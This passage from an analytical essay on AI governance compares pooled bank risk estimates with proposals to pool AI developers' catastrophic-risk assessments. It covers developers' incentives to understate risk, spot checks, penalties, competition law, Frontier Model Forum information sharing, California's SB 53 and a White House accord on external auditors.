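Suppose five banks honestly estimate a borrower's chance of default at 0.6%, 0.8%, 1%, 1.4% and 2%. The benchmark is the median, 1%, which gives the two highest banks an excuse to lower their estimates. If they move halfway towards it, to 1.2% and 1.5%, while the two lowest banks have no wish to raise theirs, the average falls from 1.16% to 1.02%. The median is still 1%, so the benchmark doesn't show the change.

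Plosser and Santos compare this danger to the newspaper beauty contest described by the economist John Maynard Keynes, in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will pick. A bank that expects supervisors to compare it with its rivals may report what it thinks those rivals will report. The estimates will then agree but contain less of the banks' private knowledge, which is the reason for collecting them.

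A floor instead limits what a bank can gain from low estimates, and no supervisor has to prove that the estimates are wrong. The committee's 2017 reforms require a bank that uses its own models to count at least 72.5% of the risk-weighted assets that a standard formula would give. If the formula gives $100 million and the bank's models give $60 million, the bank has to use $72.5 million.

However, the floor treats a bank with unusually safe loans the same as one that has understated its risks. A bank below the floor may also have little reason to choose safer borrowers, if the standard formula gives safe and risky ones the same weight. And a bank above it can still lower its estimates until it reaches the floor. The committee's 2013 report had raised a broader concern that if banks all measure risk in the same way, they may all react in the same way, which could make a crisis worse.

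An AI regulator could copy the floor if it had a standard formula for estimating risk. Suppose the formula put developer D's risk at 2%, and the regulator set the minimum for a developer's own estimate at half the formula's figure. D's own estimate of 0.5% would then count as 1% in the industry total. Nobody has such a formula for AI yet, and a poor one would give careful developers too little credit for their safeguards.

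### How developers can gain from a pool

AI developers don't have to hold capital against catastrophes, but they can still benefit from a low estimate. A developer that reports a risk above a limit may have to delay a model or pay for stronger safeguards. It can avoid this without lying. Suppose it halves its best guesses for the number of attackers, the help its model gives them and the failure rate of its safeguards, and each figure is still defensible. Because these figures are multiplied together, the final estimate falls to an eighth of what it should be, for example from 2% to 0.25%.

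A developer can also gain by learning from the others' assessments while keeping its own secret. Suppose a developer loses 3 units in secrecy by sharing its assessment, and each assessment is worth 2 units to each of the other developers. If A, B and D all share, each gains 4 and loses 3, so each is 1 unit better off. But if only B and D share, A gains 4 and loses nothing. Since B and D can make the same calculation, all three may end up sharing nothing.

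The hardest problem to detect is a developer avoiding tests that might reveal bad news. If it never tests whether a model can help with a certain attack, it has no result to report or hide. A duty to share existing assessments can encourage this, because every new test might produce a result the developer would have to disclose.

In theory, readers' suspicion of silent developers should lead most developers to disclose their risks. Suppose four developers have risks of 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%, and readers assume that any silent developer has the average risk of the silent group. If nobody discloses anything, that average is 2.1%, so the safest developer gains by disclosing. The average of the other three is 2.7%, so the one with a risk of 1% discloses too, and then the one with 2%. Only the riskiest developer stays silent, and readers can infer from its silence that its risk is the highest.

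Economists call this unravelling. Plosser and Santos point out that it fails for banks because a bank that admits to more risk needs more capital. The argument also assumes that companies know their own risk and can't lie about it. But a body that pools assessments can strengthen the effect by counting each blank at its ceiling, such as the 5% used earlier for developer C. Any developer that expects a better result then has a reason to run the test.

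### Making honest reporting worthwhile

Spot checks are cheaper than auditing everything. If 12 developers each report on three hazards, the pool has 36 entries. An assessor who picks three at random each quarter and redoes them from the original evidence has about a 29% chance of checking any given entry within a year. The assessor has to pick the entries after the developers submit their figures, or the developers will take extra care only with the entries they know will be checked. Spot checks can reveal miscounted surveys and weak elicitation, but they are worse at finding a danger nobody has tested for.

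Shared reference cases can show whether a developer's estimates are consistently low, as the shared loans did for banks. All developers could assess the same downloadable model, but none of them would lose anything by rating it honestly, so the exercise would show differences in method and reveal little about motive. The number of likely attackers is a better check, because every developer needs it for its own assessment. If one developer always gave the lowest figure, and lowered it further as its models approached a limit, its estimates would follow much the same pattern as those of the thinly capitalised banks.

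Penalties have to be large enough to outweigh the gain from misreporting after allowing for the chance of getting away with it. Honesty pays if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from misreporting.

If releasing a model early is worth $50 million and an inspector would catch one understatement in four, the penalty must exceed $200 million to deter a developer from understating its risk. The penalty must also be for something an inspector can prove. A developer that reports a 0.1% annual risk of catastrophe when the true risk is 1% will probably see no catastrophe for decades, so events will rarely prove it wrong. An inspector can much more easily show that the developer left out a test result or gave false information about the test's settings.

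Penalties also give companies a reason to keep quiet. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that sharing loses its value quickly if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or losing ground to competitors. The Forum's members are the companies that would pay the penalties, so they have an interest in this argument, but aviation regulators have accepted a version of it. American pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but not for a crime or an accident. A similar rule for AI would protect a developer that promptly reported a failed safeguard, while still punishing one that concealed it.

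The Forum also asks governments not to let voluntary sharing trigger a duty to report. This is reasonable for early warnings that may be false alarms. But if the exemption is too broad, a developer's competitors could know more about a serious danger than the regulator does.

Giving results only to contributors removes the reward for withholding. In the example with A, B and D, A would get nothing by staying out and 1 unit by joining. The pool would need to define a minimum contribution, because otherwise A could submit one harmless test and read everyone else's assessments. The rule also gives the weakest incentive to the most advanced developer, which has the most to reveal and the least to learn. Regulators also need the result but have no assessment to contribute.

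### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

By March 2025, all the AI companies in the Frontier Model Forum had signed an agreement to share safety information, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum first ran a pilot among Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The agreement covers information about weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as people trying to steal or manipulate a model; and "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously. Companies can use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, which include improving their safeguards, evaluations and plans for handling incidents.

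The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, from February 2026, reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. The Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier AI companies and to build channels to governments where needed. The Forum gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much the companies exchanged or whether one company supplied nearly all of it.

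Sharing warnings about specific problems is useful, but it doesn't combine members' risk estimates. If one organisation tells another about a jailbreak, the second can fix its own model, but neither learns how likely a catastrophe is. Pooling estimates also requires more complete reporting. A member can leave ten reassuring test results out of a warning about one alarming result, but the same omission would badly bias an estimate.

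The members could still build on the agreement. They could use their jailbreak collections to measure how often one attack defeats several companies' safeguards, and use the test datasets as anchors. They might first have to amend the agreement, since its listed purposes don't clearly include preparing a joint risk estimate for a regulator.

### Where competition law gets in the way

The Forum says its legal arrangements ensure compliance with antitrust law, the American term for competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and EU law has a similar ban. Companies can break these laws without agreeing on a price. Exchanging information that lets each company predict what the others will do, and so compete less hard, may be enough. Information about future prices and plans is the most sensitive.

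AI risk assessments can contain a good deal of commercially sensitive information. Suppose A writes in its assessment that its next model will be ready in March, and describes what the model can do and which safeguard is delaying the release. A rival that reads this will know how much time it has to finish its own model. The rival could be told that A's risk was 1% last quarter without learning any of those details.

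Talks about safety can even make products worse. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million over a cartel with Daimler, which escaped a fine by reporting it. The carmakers had held technical meetings about cleaning diesel exhaust and agreed not to compete by cleaning it better than the law required. AI developers who told each other how much risk they would accept could reach a similar understanding that none of them needed to do better.

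Aggregation helps because a total reveals less about each company's plans. For many years, American authorities had a guideline on exchanging such data, which they wrote for health care but companies in other industries also followed. Under the guideline, the authorities would not normally challenge an exchange if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, at least five companies contributed to each statistic and none accounted for more than 25% of it. They withdrew the guideline in 2023 as outdated, so meeting its conditions no longer offers the same assurance. The industry total for A, B and D would not have met them, because it had only three contributors and B accounted for 57% of the risk.

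A trusted intermediary can read the plans behind each estimate and keep them from the other companies. Using an intermediary doesn't in itself make the exchange legal, because both companies could still be liable if it passed A's plans on to B. They would take a greater legal risk if, beyond sharing results, they agreed to postpone their next models. A government could reduce that risk by deciding itself whether to postpone them.

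### What California requires

As of December 2026, California's SB 53 comes closest to collecting confidential risk assessments from several AI developers. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives its starting date as 1 January 2026. Under *SB 53*, the state's public records law doesn't cover developers' regular summaries of the risks of using their models internally. The exemption gives developers one less reason to leave out bad news, but it also stops outside researchers from checking the summaries for suspiciously low figures.

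The rules are different for models that developers release. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that, on release, developers must publish the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and describe the role of any outside evaluators. They can do this in the system cards that many already publish, and they can redact trade secrets. The public therefore learns more about released models, which it can already test, than about unreleased ones.

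The California Legislature's analysis of the bill adds that the state's annual public report will anonymise incidents and leave out the risk summaries. There are so few large developers that readers may still be able to guess which company an incident involved. The Forum warns that if the definition of an incident is vague, companies will interpret it differently, and a count of incidents will reflect their reporting habits as much as their safety.

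SB 53 addresses only some of the incentives to misreport. A developer has to send a summary of "any assessment" of internal-use risk, so a developer that assesses less has less to send. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that a developer's published safety framework must also cover such risks, which makes them hard to ignore completely. But the developer still decides how thoroughly to assess them. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. That exception would probably protect a developer that always reported the low end of a defensible range of risk estimates.

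The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. With a one in four chance of detection, the expected penalty is at most $250,000, which is trivial compared with the value of releasing a leading model early. Bad publicity may well deter developers more. The law's protections for whistleblowers may also help, because employees are most likely to know about a test the company left out.

Another weakness is the law's limited coverage. The duty to send summaries applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Z.ai's 2025 revenue was far below that. The law's compute threshold also excludes most of Anthropic's 2026 models, so a developer could comply fully and still leave some of its most capable models out of its summaries.

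### The White House accord and federal proposals

The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) describes a June executive order that asks companies to let the government test their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, the National Security Agency and other agencies will build a classified benchmark to decide which models qualify. The benchmark would measure several companies' models on one scale, at least for cyber capabilities, and its secret questions would be harder to train for. But any company can decline to take part, and the public won't see the benchmark.

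The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September, signed by President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's promise that each company will work with an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether its "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".

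That wording covers whether a company's safeguards work as the company designed them to, not how much risk remains. A developer with weak controls that worked as planned could get a good report. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or specify a single testing method, although the companies promise to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

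*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out the dates that the companies and the White House agreed on in December. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. Each will also aim to have an independent board committee meet by the second date to review its compliance. Companies may therefore choose their auditors a month before settling the standards those auditors could check. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Since the standards are internal, the six companies' auditors could also each check against a different list.

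The EU Code sets a quality standard for evaluations but does not require developers to run the same ones. A bill in Congress would go further, though it has not become law. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would create a programme of standardised, classified testing at the Department of Energy. Developers would have to take part before releasing advanced models, and would face fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. A month-long violation would cost at least $30 million, thirty times SB 53's maximum for a single violation.
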